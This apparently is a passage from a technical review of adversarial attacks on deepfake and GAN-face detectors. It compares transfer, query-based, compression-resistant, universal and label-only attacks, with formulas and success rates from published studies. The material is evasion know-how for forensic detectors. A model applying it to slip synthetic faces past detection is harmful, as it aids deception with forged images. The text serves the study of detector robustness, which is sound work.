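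The success rate fell from 93.7% to 75.1% without access to the model, even though the black-box version changed the faces more, by about 2.4 grey levels instead of 0.9. With the same limit on distortion, the drop might have been larger.

Zhao and Stamm called their black-box setting "zero-knowledge" because the attacker never sees the target detector or its answers and does not know its architecture. They trained the attack network on a separate set of fakes, but they appear to have trained the attacker's detectors, which guided that network, on the same 120,000 images as the target. An attacker facing a private detector would have to collect different training images.

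Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Fake-Faces Detectors Under White and Black Box Scenarios*, also trained networks to alter fake faces. When the detector is known, their network alters the face to fool it without upsampling or downsampling, which is a sensible precaution because upsampling leaves traces. When the detector is unknown, real photographs guide the training instead. An additional network, the Real Extractor, compares the features of the altered faces with those of the photographs and keeps them similar. They report that the method lowered detection accuracy and transferred well.

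### Removing the generator's traces

In *Black-Box Attack against GAN-Generated Image Detector with Contrastive Perturbation*, Lou, Cao and Lin (2022) tried instead to remove the traces left by the GAN. The ideal training data would be pairs of pictures with the same content, one from a GAN and one from a camera. Such pairs do not exist, because the people in GAN portraits are not real and cannot be photographed.

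They made substitutes for the missing photographs by running GAN faces through GANprintR, an earlier program that had learned to reconstruct real faces and tends to lose GAN traces in the process. They kept only the pairs in which a detector was at least 80% sure that the original was fake and gave the cleaned version less than a 30% chance of being fake. They then trained a network to alter GAN faces, using a contrastive loss, which rewards similarity to one example and difference from another:

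loss = |output − cleaned version| ÷ |output − original|

The loss falls as the output moves closer to the cleaned version and away from the original fake.

The tests used 36,000 faces from six GANs and three existing detectors. One was the Wang detector and another was its successor by Gragnaniello and colleagues. The third, from the software company Kitware, had learned from StyleGAN2 images. The table gives the share of fakes that each detector still caught:

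| Detector | No attack | Slight blur | GANprintR | Contrastive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | 93.2% | 82.7% | 74.0% | 68.1% |
| Gragnaniello | 99.5% | 99.3% | 91.2% | 88.9% |
| Kitware | 78.3% | 52.4% | 74.4% | 73.3% |

These rates have no white-box counterpart because the attack never uses a target detector's gradient. The attack worked best on the Wang detector, especially on StyleGAN2 faces, where detection fell from 92% to 43%. The other two detectors still caught most of the fakes they had caught before. Slightly blurring the image, which needs no training, weakened the Kitware detector far more than the contrastive attack did.

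The Kitware average also includes StarGAN, an older generator whose faces became easier to detect after the attack. The detector caught only 11% of them before the attack and 34% after it. The network had apparently removed some traces and left others that the detector could recognise. On the remaining five GANs, the average detection rate fell from 92% to 81%.

The Wang and Kitware detectors were stricter tests than those in the two studies with figures for unseen face detectors, because other groups had built them with their own training images and Lou and colleagues used neither in preparing the attack. The Gragnaniello detector was not entirely unseen, because Lou and colleagues used its scores to choose which pairs went into the training set. Even so, the attack made it miss only about one in ten of the fakes it had previously detected.

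## Why do reported black-box success rates range from under 10% to over 90%?

A perturbation transfers better the more similarly the surrogate and target detectors respond to the same pixel changes. Reported success rates vary because published tests differ in how similar the two detectors were and in how far the attack pushed images past the surrogate's threshold. Mamede and colleagues tested 3,540 pairings of deepfake detectors and found average success rates of 7% and 20% for their two attacks. Serrano and colleagues found a rate of 90% for PGD, using five detectors trained on the same videos.

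### How much of an attack carries over

The toy detector from earlier shows how the loss arises. An attacker runs FGSM on a surrogate, moving every input by ε in the direction that lowers the surrogate's logit. Where the target's weight has the same sign as the surrogate's, the move also lowers the target's logit. Where the signs differ, the move raises it. If all n of the target's weights have size m, and the signs agree for a share p of the inputs, the target's logit falls by

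ε·m·n·p − ε·m·n·(1 − p) = (2p − 1) × ε·m·n

The last factor, ε·m·n, is the fall that an attacker with the target's own weights would achieve. An attacker with a surrogate achieves a fraction 2p − 1 of that fall, which is the full amount when all the signs agree and zero when half of them do. If fewer than half agree, the attack makes the fake look more fake.

The fake in the example has a logit of +4, so the attack works once the logit has fallen by more than 4:

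| Change to each input (grey levels) | Fall in the logit with full access | Share of signs that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | more than 84% |
| 2 | 11.8 | more than 67% |
| 4 | 23.6 | more than 58% |
| 8 | 47.2 | more than 54% |

At 8 grey levels, a common budget, a surrogate seems to need only 54% sign agreement with the target. That is still well above chance, because random signs across 150,528 inputs would typically agree within about 0.1 percentage points of 50%. A surrogate reaches 54% only if it has learned something that the target has also learned.

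Real detectors have weights of many sizes, so it matters most that the surrogate matches the signs of the target's largest weights. If the target has four weights of sizes 6, 1, 1 and 1, and the surrogate has the right sign only for the largest, an attack that changes each input by ε still lowers the logit by 6ε − 3ε = 3ε, a third of the white-box effect.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the general rule. They approximated the target's loss as linear around the original image and asked how much a perturbation computed on the surrogate would raise it. For an ℓ2 budget of ε, the answer is

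rise in loss = ε × (length of the target's gradient) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two detectors' gradients. The length of the target's gradient sets the most that any attacker could achieve, and the cosine is the fraction left after the transfer. In the toy example, if the surrogate's weights are also all the same size, the cosine equals 2p − 1.

A third factor is how much the surrogate model's loss would change if the attacker retrained the model on a fresh sample of the same kind of data. If the loss would change a lot, the attack is probably exploiting quirks of one training run.

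They tested such attacks on classifiers of handwritten digits and Android malware, not on fake-image detectors. For the digits, they trained the target on 5,900 images of eights and nines and the surrogate on 5,900 others, and repeated this for ten random splits. The black-box error rate came closer to the white-box rate when the surrogate's gradient was more closely aligned with the target's. Attacks generally transferred better from simpler surrogates, whose weights had been kept small in training, than from complex ones of the same type, even when the surrogates had only a fifth of the data. Simpler targets were also harder to fool, because their gradients were smaller.

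An attacker cannot use the formula to predict success, since computing the angle requires the target's gradient.

### Why real networks depart from the formula

The formula treats each detector's gradient as fixed, but a neural network's gradient changes as the image changes. A white-box attacker can adjust for this by recomputing the target's gradient after every step, but an attacker with a surrogate can recompute only the surrogate's gradient, so the perturbation may overfit to the surrogate. With real networks, an attack can therefore lose more of its effectiveness in transfer than the agreement between the two gradients at the original image would suggest.

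Liu and colleagues moved a photograph along the gradient of one object classifier, VGG-16, and tracked how another, ResNet-152, labelled it. As the photograph moved further, ResNet-152 soon mislabelled it, then labelled it correctly again, and switched back and forth before its labels stayed wrong. With a linear two-class detector, an image that has crossed the threshold can't cross back if it keeps moving in the same direction.

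Li and colleagues suspected the same effect in detectors of resized images. When they raised the margin by which the Carlini-Wagner attack had to fool the surrogate from 80 to 100, success on the target fell from 85% to 80%. They suggested that some images had moved so far that they crossed the target's decision boundary twice.

Two other studies examined curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found in a regression that gradient similarity and curvature were both highly significant predictors of classifiers' accuracy under transferred attacks. *TRS* (2021) proved upper and lower limits on how often attacks transfer between two models. The limits move closer together as the models become smoother, so gradient similarity predicts transfer best for models with little curvature.

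The formula can also be too pessimistic. Liu and colleagues found an average cosine of only 0.01 to 0.04 between two networks' gradients, which implies that 96% to 99% of the effect should be lost in transfer. Yet a single step along one network's gradient, with a typical change of about 23 grey levels, fooled the other networks on 75% to 93% of the photographs, compared with 14% to 33% for random noise of the same size. At such distances, the networks evidently shared weaknesses that their gradients at the original photograph did not reveal.

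### Attacks that stop too early

An attack that looks for the smallest change usually stops just after the surrogate's classification flips. The toy detector shows why such an attack transfers badly. Suppose the surrogate, like the target, has weights of 0.01 and gives the fake a logit of +4. The attack stops when the surrogate's logit reaches 0, after changing each input by 0.68 grey levels. The target's logit has then fallen by only (2p − 1) × 4, so it is still positive unless every sign agrees.

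| Share of signs that agree | Target's logit when the surrogate's reaches 0 | Surrogate's logit when the target's reaches 0 | Change needed to fool the target (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | −1 | 0.85 |
| 75% | 2.0 | −4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 3.2 | −16 | 3.4 |
| 55% | 3.6 | −36 | 6.8 |

The third column shows how far past the surrogate's threshold the attacker has to aim. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, κ controls this margin, and it has to be larger when the surrogate is worse. An attack with κ = 0 would transfer only if the target had assigned the original image a lower probability of being fake than the surrogate had.

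Measurements on image classifiers fit this account. *TREND* (2020) reports that PGD transferred more readily than two attacks that search for small perturbations, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0. Raising κ to 30 made the Carlini-Wagner attack transfer better but enlarged the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner needed a κ of about 20 for their attack to transfer between ordinary digit classifiers, and 40 when the target was a distilled network.

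On detectors of ordinary edits, the larger margin that Li and colleagues used also helped when the attacker had trained the surrogate on photographs from a different collection. The table gives the range of success rates on the target for four attacks, first when they stopped at the surrogate's boundary and then with the largest margin tested:

| What differed between surrogate and target | Median filtering, no margin | Median filtering, large margin | Resizing, no margin | Resizing, large margin |
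|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 0–27% | 84–97% | 0–2% | 52–84% |
| Training photographs | 0–8% | 92–97% | 6–13% | 39–83% |
| Both | 0–3% | 78–86% | 1–2% | 17–40% |

With no margin, the attacks on median-filter detectors often needed only one or two steps, which left the images barely past the surrogate's boundary. These results alone would suggest that such attacks hardly ever transfer, as Barni and colleagues concluded. They proposed that forensic analysts could exploit this by keeping a detector's details secret from attackers. The results in the table suggest that secrecy gives much less protection against a stronger attack, although it still helped the resizing detectors when both the architecture and the photographs differed. A larger margin also did little for another pair of resizing detectors, where success rose only to about 20%. Li and colleagues attributed this to a surrogate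 whose gradient had almost vanished.

Transfer may depend on more than how far the image goes past the boundary. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) derives a limit on how badly a transferred attack can do. The limit depends on how well the image fools the surrogates, how different the surrogates are from the targets, and how sharply the surrogates' output would change if the image moved slightly. An image in a flat region, where small movements barely change the output, should transfer better.

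### Sixty detectors compared

Most studies of deepfake detectors have too few surrogates and targets to separate these influences. Mamede and colleagues built 60 detectors for this purpose by combining every option from three lists:

- Six backbones, or basic network designs. Three are convolutional networks (ResNet-34, Xception and EfficientNet-B4) and three are transformers (DeiT-S, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T).
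- Two kinds of pretraining, meaning the task that the network learned before it learned to detect fakes. One was classifying the everyday photographs in ImageNet and the other was recognising faces.
- Five sets of fake training images. Four contain one type each (face swaps, re-enactments, wholly synthetic faces or edited faces) and the fifth combines all four.

They then attacked 2,000 fakes, 500 of each type, using each detector in turn as the surrogate. No pixel value could change by more than 8 grey levels. They tested each perturbed image on the other 59 detectors, which gives 60 × 59 = 3,540 pairings of surrogate and target for each attack.

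One attack was a version of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, that combined an automatically tuned form of PGD, a search for the smallest change that works, and a random search that needs no gradients. The other was a Carlini-Wagner attack adapted to the same pixel limit. At each of its 100 steps, it averaged the loss over ten copies of the image, each randomly rotated, shifted and resized by a small amount, with faint noise added, so the perturbation could not depend on the exact position of each pixel.

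With full access, AutoAttack succeeded on 99.78% of the fakes that the detectors had originally caught, and the Carlini-Wagner attack on 99.96%. On a different detector, their average success rates fell to 7.21% and 19.52%. Because the attacks almost never failed on the detectors they were optimised against, weak optimisation in the ordinary sense can't explain the drop.

The attacks transferred less often than the toy detector would suggest for a budget of 8 grey levels, possibly because they did not use that budget to push far past the surrogate's threshold. The Carlini-Wagner attack used a κ of 1, so it stopped once all ten copies were past the threshold by a margin of 1. In the toy example, that margin is enough only if 90% of the signs agree. The comparison is loose because logit scales differ between networks, but a larger κ might well have raised the transfer rate.

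### What makes two detectors alike

To isolate each influence, Mamede and colleagues compared pairings that differed in one respect. For the effect of a shared backbone, for example, they held the pretraining and training data of both detectors fixed. They then compared cases where the backbones matched with cases where they did not. The table gives the average increase in success rate, in percentage points:

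| What the surrogate and target share | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner with transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Fake training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight increases were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The last row excludes pairs with the same backbone, so it measures only the broader similarity.

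The two attacks evidently depend on different similarities between detectors. AutoAttack transferred mainly between detectors with the same backbone, with average success rates of 21% to 32%, depending on the backbone. The Carlini-Wagner attack relied more on what the detectors had learned. Mamede and colleagues suggested that a shared backbone may make two detectors sensitive to the same small changes, while shared data may lead different networks to use the same clues. They did not measure the gradients, so they could not check this explanation against the theory of Demontis and colleagues. They also did not test whether the random transformations, the margin or something else made the Carlini-Wagner attack transfer better.

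The effect of pretraining is the most useful to an attacker. Developers often take a published, pretrained network and train it further to detect fakes. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded 27% of the time when the surrogate and target had both been pretrained on ImageNet, and 33% when both had been pretrained on face recognition. When their pretraining differed, it succeeded 6% or 12% of the time, depending on which was the surrogate. The later training apparently leaves many of the original sensitivities in place. An attacker who downloads the same public weights can therefore build a surrogate that partly resembles the target without seeing the target's training images.

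No group of detectors made consistently better surrogates than another. Mamede and colleagues tested whether attacks transferred better in one direction than the other between transformers and convolutional networks, between detectors with the two kinds of pretraining, and between detectors trained on one type of fake and on all four. None of the differences was significant after correction. This does not contradict Demontis and colleagues' finding that simpler surrogates work better, because none of these comparisons varied simplicity within one type of network.

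### The result for wholly synthetic faces

The result closest to GAN-face detection comes from pairs of detectors both trained on wholly synthetic faces. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 29% of the fakes that the target detector had caught. The rate was 32% for detectors trained on face swaps, 33% for re-enactments, 21% for edited faces and 37% for all four types together.

The 29% figure is for detectors trained on wholly synthetic faces, but the study used the same 2,000 attacked images for every detector, and three-quarters of them were other kinds of fake. Detectors trained on synthetic faces had AUCs of 0.90 to 1.00 on those faces but only 0.65 to 0.83 on the full mixture, so the calculation included some fakes of kinds that neither detector had learned to find. The study gives no separate figure for GAN faces.

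Each of the 60 detectors was trained only once, so the study can't show how much the rates would change if the same detector were retrained. The main pattern still held when Mamede and colleagues left out one backbone or one training set at a time.

### What the oracle rates mean

An average over surrogates describes an attacker who picks one at random and submits one image. Mamede and colleagues also calculated what they call an oracle rate, which counts a fake as a success if any of its perturbed versions fools the target. Each fake had 118 versions, one for each combination of 59 surrogates and two attacks. On average, at least one version worked for 96.37% of the fakes. Even for the most resistant of the 60 detectors, the rate was 63%.

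A stricter oracle excludes every surrogate that has the target's backbone or whose training set contains all of the target's fake training images. This leaves 30 surrogates for a target trained on one type of fake and 40 for a target trained on all four. The average success rate was 64.48% with both attacks, 62.59% with Carlini-Wagner alone, and 29.71% with AutoAttack alone.

| How the attacker chooses the image | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner with transformations | Either attack |
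|---|---|---|---|
| One surrogate, averaged over all 59 | 7.21% | 19.52% | – |
| Best of all 59 surrogates | 91.90% | 90.01% | 96.37% |
| Best of 30 or 40 less similar surrogates | 29.71% | 62.59% | 64.48% |

The oracle rates are upper bounds for this collection of attacked images, because they rely on choosing a version that works after running all 118 through the target. An attacker who cannot see the target's verdicts cannot make that choice.

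The oracle rate can also be high even if each surrogate is poor, because only one of many attempts has to succeed. If the 59 AutoAttack versions of a fake each had an independent 7.21% chance of success, at least one would work for 98.8% of the fakes. The actual rate was lower, at 91.90%, because the attempts are not independent and nearly all of them fail on certain fakes.

The oracle rates are more realistic for a website that returns a verdict on every upload, since an attacker could submit one version after another. That attacker would need up to 118 uploads per face and would be relying on responses from the target. Mamede and colleagues conclude only that a low success rate from one surrogate is not evidence that a detector is robust, and the oracle results support this.

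Even under the strict oracle, the attacker has considerable advantages. All 60 detectors were trained on the same real photographs, and a strict surrogate could share the target's pretraining. A real attacker might have neither advantage, but could compute one perturbation on several surrogates at once, a method Liu and colleagues found worked well against object classifiers. Mamede and colleagues computed each perturbation on a single detector, so their results do not measure how well a combined attack would do.

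### Five detectors trained on the same videos

Serrano and colleagues obtained much higher rates in a smaller experiment designed mainly to test adversarial training. They trained five detectors on FaceForensics++, which contains real videos and face swaps and re-enactments made with four methods, but no wholly synthetic faces.

The detectors use different evidence. Xception is a general image classifier, and UCF is designed to separate signs of forgery from the content of the picture. RECCE is trained to reconstruct faces as well as classify them. SPSL uses distortions in the frequency spectrum, and SRM combines the picture with a filtered version that brings out fine noise.

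The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 9 grey levels. PGD took four steps of 4 levels from a random starting point. The third attack, FPBA, was designed for fake-image detectors and alters both pixels and frequencies. They tested all three on new images from FaceForensics++ and on images from a second face-swap collection, Celeb-DF-V2:

| Attacked images | Detector used to compute the attack | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
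|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | The target itself | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| FaceForensics++ | A different detector | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% |
| Celeb-DF-V2 | The target itself | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| Celeb-DF-V2 | A different detector | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

On FaceForensics++, FPBA's success rate fell 26 points when the attacker switched to a surrogate model. This was a larger drop than for either of the other attacks, even though FPBA was designed for this kind of detector.

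### Why the two studies disagree

PGD's 89.8% success rate is more than four times the higher of the two averages reported by Mamede and colleagues, although the budgets hardly differ. In the toy example, raising the budget from 8 to 9 grey levels lowers the share of signs that must agree only from 54.2% to 53.8%.

The definitions of success also differ, but this matters little on FaceForensics++. Mamede and colleagues count only fakes that the target detected before the attack. Serrano and colleagues count every attacked image that the target misclassifies, including any it would have misclassified without the attack. They do not report the original error rate, but it was probably low, since the average AUC on unattacked images was 0.954. If it was 10%, and those images stayed misclassified, the attack would have fooled 88.7% of the rest, so the difference in definition would change the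 success rate by about one percentage point.

Shared training data explains more of the variation. In Serrano et al., every surrogate was trained on the same videos as its target, and the attacked images came from the collection used in training, so the surrogate and target were more likely to recognise a fake by the same traces. In Mamede et al., the two detectors in most pairs were trained on different kinds of fake.

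But shared data cannot be the whole explanation. When both detectors in Mamede and colleagues' study were trained on all four types of fake, the Carlini-Wagner attack still succeeded only 37% of the time. Adding the full effects of shared data, pretraining and backbone to that attack's overall average of 19.5% gives a rough estimate of 73%. This is too high, because the average already includes some pairs that share these things, yet it is still well short of 89.8%. Zhao and Stamm also appear to have trained all their detectors on the same images, but PGD transferred only 6.5% of the time in their tests on GAN faces.

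Part of the remaining difference is probably how far the attacks pushed images past the surrogate's decision boundary. Standard PGD keeps raising the loss for its full number of steps, even after the surrogate's classification changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack in Mamede and colleagues used a small margin, and its objective does not reward exceeding it. Because the margin had a large effect in Li and colleagues, a big difference in transfer would not be surprising.

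The five detectors may also be more alike than their descriptions suggest. Serrano and colleagues describe them by the evidence each one uses and do not state whether any share a backbone. Sharing a backbone made a difference of 13 to 22 points in the study by Mamede and colleagues. No one has yet run the PGD attack from one study on the detectors from the other, so we cannot say precisely how much each cause contributes to the gap.

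### What "cross-dataset" means

Serrano and colleagues concluded from the Celeb-DF-V2 results that attackers do not need access to the defender's data distribution. The results do not support this, because every detector was trained on FaceForensics++ and only the attacked images came from Celeb-DF-V2.

The labels come from *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023), which sorts attacks by whether the attacker and the victim have the same dataset, the same type of model and the same balance of classes. In that scheme, a dataset mismatch means that the two datasets come from different sources. When Serrano and colleagues run their "cross-dataset" test with the same detector, the attacker has the network under attack, so by the usual definition this is a white-box attack on unfamiliar images.

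This makes the 65.1% for PGD hard to explain. With the target's own gradient and the same budget, PGD had succeeded on 99.6% of the FaceForensics++ images. All three attacks also did slightly better on Celeb-DF-V2 when they were computed on a different detector, so lack of access to the target apparently did not limit them on these images. A transferred attack can sometimes beat a white-box one if the target's gradient is misleading, but Serrano and colleagues do not investigate whether that happened.

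Mistakes that the detectors made before any attack also inflate the Celeb-DF-V2 success rates more than the FaceForensics++ ones. Without an attack, the detectors' average AUC on Celeb-DF-V2 was only 0.798. If, for example, they already misclassified 30% of the images and those images stayed misclassified, the 66.7% for transferred PGD would mean that the attack fooled the target on 52% of the images it had classified correctly. The 49.2% for FGSM would mean 27%.

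Only experiments that train the surrogate on different data can measure how much lacking the target's training data lowers an attack's success rate. In Mamede and colleagues' tests on deepfake detectors, training the surrogate on a different type of fake but the same real photographs lowered the success rate by 19 points for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 3 points for AutoAttack. In Li and colleagues' tests on edit detectors, the photographs differed too, and an attack with a large enough margin still succeeded between 39% and 97% of the time when the surrogate and target had the same architecture.

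## Can an attack be built from a detector's answers alone, and does it survive compression?

An attacker who lacks a detector's weights can still estimate its gradient by submitting many slightly different images and comparing the scores. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Deepfakes*, needed about 1,000 queries per video frame to get 95% of fake frames past one detector and 86% past another. JPEG compression lowered these rates to 64% and 78%. A version of the attack designed to withstand such processing raised the rate for the first detector to 84% but left the rate for the second at 78%. The fakes were face swaps and re-enactments, not wholly synthetic GAN faces.

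### Estimating a gradient from scores

The most direct way to estimate a gradient from the detector's scores is to change one pixel value at a time and measure how the score changes. For a 224×224 image, a single gradient would take about 150,000 queries. Hussain and colleagues used natural evolution strategies (NES), which changes all the pixels at once and needs fewer queries.

The attacker generates a pattern of random noise, adds it to one copy of the image, subtracts it from another, and submits both. If the first copy gets the higher probability of "real", adding the pattern helps. If the second does, subtracting it helps. The larger the difference between the two scores, the more the pattern counts. With k pairs, the estimated gradient is

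g = (1 ÷ 2kσ) × Σ uᵢ · [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)]

where x is the current image, F is the detector's probability of "real", uᵢ is a noise pattern and σ is the strength of the noise. The attacker moves every pixel value by one grey level in the direction of the sign of g, then repeats the process with new noise. Hussain and colleagues used ten pairs per step and up to 100 steps, with a budget of 16 grey levels.

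Ten pairs give a very poor estimate of 150,528 numbers. On the toy detector from earlier, it would have the right sign for only about 50.3% of the inputs. A step of one grey level would lower the logit by about 0.04, compared with 5.9 for an attacker with the weights. But these small gains add up, while most of the random movement cancels out. After about 100 steps, or 2,000 queries, the logit would fall from +4 to 0, and a typical input would have moved by about 10 grey levels. The real attack needed fewer queries, averaging 985 per frame.

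The attacker needs a precise score for each face. On the toy detector, with noise of about one grey level, the probabilities for the two copies would typically differ by only 0.05 percentage points. A website that rounded its scores to whole percentages would usually return the same number for both, so the attacker would need stronger noise. Hussain and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows how the detector finds and crops the face.

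### Success before and after compression

The two detectors, XceptionNet and MesoNet, each classify one cropped face at a time. Hussain and colleagues attacked 70 videos from each of the four forgery methods in FaceForensics++. They saved the results without compression and as Motion JPEG, which compresses every frame as a separate JPEG image. The table gives the share of attacked frames that each detector labelled real:

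| Attack | Detector | Average largest change (grey levels) | Uncompressed | After JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | XceptionNet | 1 | 99.9% | 58.5% |
| White-box | MesoNet | 2 | 98.2% | 92.7% |
| Query | XceptionNet | 11 | 94.7% | 63.7% |
| Query | MesoNet | 16 | 85.9% | 78.2% |

The paper's text gives slightly higher averages than the table for the query attack on uncompressed video (97.04% and 86.70%), but the table's figures match the averages of the results for the four forgery methods.

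These rates include frames that the detectors would have missed without the attack. This matters little for XceptionNet, which was about 96% accurate before the attack, but more for MesoNet, which was only 84% accurate. If MesoNet already missed 16% of the fake frames, the query attack fooled it on about 83% of the fake frames it had caught.

On XceptionNet, the query attack changed pixels up to 11 times as much as the white-box attack but survived compression only slightly better. Results on the toy detector suggest that this is because only a small part of the change in a query attack has much effect on the score, and the rest is leftover noise.

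Whether an attack survived compression also depended on the forgery method. After compression, XceptionNet labelled as real only 23.5% of the FaceSwap frames altered by the query attack, compared with 94.2% for NeuralTextures, the only one of the four methods that uses a GAN. But XceptionNet was also worst at detecting NeuralTextures before any attack, and on MesoNet another method had the highest rate, so these results do not show that GAN-made faces are generally easier to disguise.

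### Allowing for compression in advance

Saving an image in whole grey levels can erase very small changes, and JPEG compression removes more because it stores fine detail only roughly. An attacker can prepare for this with expectation over transformation (EOT). Instead of optimising the result for one exact image, EOT optimises the average result over many randomly altered copies:

loss(x) = (1 ÷ n) × Σ max(Z_fake(tᵢ(x)) − Z_real(tᵢ(x)), 0)

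Each tᵢ is a random alteration, and Z_fake and Z_real are the detector's two outputs. A perturbation that works only when every pixel stays in place scores poorly on this average.

At each step of the white-box attack, Hussain and colleagues used 12 altered copies: three blurred, three with added noise, three shifted by up to 20 pixels in each direction, and three shrunk to between a half and a fifth of their size and enlarged again. They did not include JPEG compression, but the method probably still helps the attack survive it because blurring and shrinking also remove fine detail, as JPEG does.

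For the query attack, they gave each noisy copy a random alteration and raised the number of copies per step from 20 to 80. This roughly doubled the average number of queries, to 2,153 per frame. The table gives the share of frames labelled real after JPEG compression:

| Attack | Detector | Without EOT | With EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | XceptionNet | 58.5% | 98.2% |
| White-box | MesoNet | 92.7% | 99.5% |
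| Query | XceptionNet | 63.7% | 83.9% |
| Query | MesoNet | 78.2% | 78.3% |

EOT accounts for only part of the first increase, because it also made the white-box perturbations about three times as large. Hussain and colleagues compared the attack with and without EOT at the same perturbation size, 0.008 (2 grey levels). After compression, 84.96% of the frames passed with EOT and 74.69% without it. The uncompressed rates in this comparison match those for XceptionNet. Doubling the perturbation without EOT therefore raised the success rate by 16 points, and using EOT at that size added another 10. Increasing the size of the EOT perturbations further added the remaining 13 points.

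For the query attack on XceptionNet, the size of the perturbation hardly changed, so it can't explain the 20-point gain. Part of the gain may come from the extra copies, which make the gradient estimate more accurate.

Most online video uses stronger compression than Motion JPEG. Hussain and colleagues also saved the white-box EOT videos in H.264, the usual format for MP4 files. Even at a high compression setting, 80.39% of the frames passed XceptionNet and 90.50% passed MesoNet. They did not report this test for the query attack.

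There is less evidence on compression for GAN images. Carlini and Farid reported that their one-level changes could still fool the Wang detector after JPEG compression, but the success rates in their text are for uncompressed images.

### A detector that reads several frames

A detector that looks at several frames together could detect flicker that isn't visible in a single frame. Hussain and colleagues tested one such detector, from the third-placed team in Facebook's DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC). It reads seven face crops at a time, taken a fifteenth of a second apart. Before any attack, it caught 91.74% of the sequences from 200 fake videos.

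| Attack | Average largest change (grey levels) | Uncompressed | After JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 9 | 100% | 77.7% |
| White-box with EOT | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Query | 16 | 88.0% | 24.4% |
| Query with EOT | 16 | 88.2% | 51.0% |

Both attacks still worked on uncompressed video when the detector read several frames, though the white-box attack needed larger changes than it did against the single-frame detectors. Compression weakened the query attack much more. The detector still caught three-quarters of the attacked sequences without EOT and about half with it. The attack had used nearly all of its 16-level limit, so there was little room to strengthen it.

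### Transfer between different pipelines

In *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection*, Neekhara and three co-authors from Facebook argued that a platform can easily stop query attacks by limiting queries and hiding its scores. They studied transfer attacks instead, using four detectors from the top three DFDC entries.

Transfer is harder between complete detection systems than between the networks alone, because each system first finds and crops the face, then resizes it and rescales its pixel values. If the surrogate and the target crop the face differently, a perturbation computed for one reaches the other shifted and stretched. An attacker can use EOT to prepare for this too. Neekhara and his co-authors did so with random shifts, resizing and noise, within the same 16-level budget.

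The attacks tried to reverse the detector's verdict on 100 fake and 100 real videos. Success rates count only the videos that the target detector had originally labelled correctly. Every attack succeeded on the detector it was computed on. The table gives the average success rate on the other three detectors. The last column is for a single reusable perturbation, described below.

| Detector used to compute the attack | Face finder | Without EOT | With EOT | Reusable perturbation |
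|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7, team Selim | MTCNN | 51.7% | 74.5% | 76.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7, NTech Lab | DSFD | 70.0% | 82.5% | 83.7% |
| XceptionNet, Team WM | RetinaFace | 12.5% | 42.8% | 52.8% |
| EfficientNet-B3, Team WM | RetinaFace | 19.5% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

The overall average success rate rose from 38% without EOT to 61% with it. The typical largest change also rose, from about 2 grey levels to 3.4, so larger perturbations again explain some of the gain. They probably explain less of it for the Selim detector, where the change grew only from 1.8 to 2.6 levels while the success rate rose by 23 points.

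Differences in face extraction were not the main obstacle to transfer. The two Team WM detectors use the same face finder, but without EOT, attacks made on one fooled the other only 12% and 22% of the time. The two EfficientNet-B7 detectors use different face finders, and attacks between them succeeded 59.5% and 94% of the time. This fits the finding of Mamede and colleagues that a shared backbone helps attacks transfer.

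The average transfer rate was far higher here than the 20% that Mamede and colleagues found for their Carlini-Wagner attack, which also used EOT. All the teams had the same competition videos to train on, and the attack without EOT continued until the surrogate gave the wrong label a score above 0.99. The detectors were also weak even before any attack, with AUCs of only about 0.72 on the competition's test set. *Exposing Vulnerabilities of Deepfake Detection Systems with Robust Attacks* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021), which combines the two studies, reports these transfer rates for uncompressed video, so it is unknown how many of the transferred attacks would survive compression.

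### One perturbation for every video

Computing a new perturbation for each frame takes time and some expertise. Neekhara and his co-authors also made universal perturbations, which an attacker computes once and adds to every frame of any video. They trained one to make fakes look real and another to make real videos look fake, using 100 videos that were not in the test set. They applied random alterations during training, as in EOT.

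With a limit of 40 grey levels, each universal perturbation succeeded on every test video when the attacker had access to the detector. Against other detectors, success ranged from 20% to 94.5% and averaged 68%. This was higher than for the frame-by-frame attacks, but the limit was two and a half times as large and the changes were easier to see. According to the paper, the perturbation was fairly imperceptible below about 26 levels.

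The main advantage is convenience, because someone with technical skill could compute the pattern and share it with others, who could use it without running an attack themselves.

### When the detector returns only a label

Hiding the scores stops the basic form of NES, but other attacks need only the label. They typically start from an image the detector labels real and move it towards the fake image, checking that the label stays the same.

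Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Face Forgery Detection*, found that existing attacks using only a detector's answers almost always failed when they started from random noise, because the detectors labelled noisy faces fake. The researchers instead started from a real person's photograph, adjusted with a face-recognition network. They then used a binary search to find how much of the difference between the photograph and the fake they could remove before the label changed. Next, the attack tried random changes to the image's frequencies and random sign flips in the perturbation, kept those that left the label as "real", and gradually tightened the limit on how much each pixel could change.

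In tests on six detectors and two collections of face swaps and re-enactments, with a final budget of about 13 grey levels, the attack succeeded on 97% to 100% of the fakes. Successful attacks took between 13 and 283 queries on average, depending on the detector and the collection. In seven of the twelve tests the median was 12 queries, and the binary search uses ten of those. For at least half of the faces in those tests, a faint imprint of a real photograph was apparently almost enough to fool the detector.

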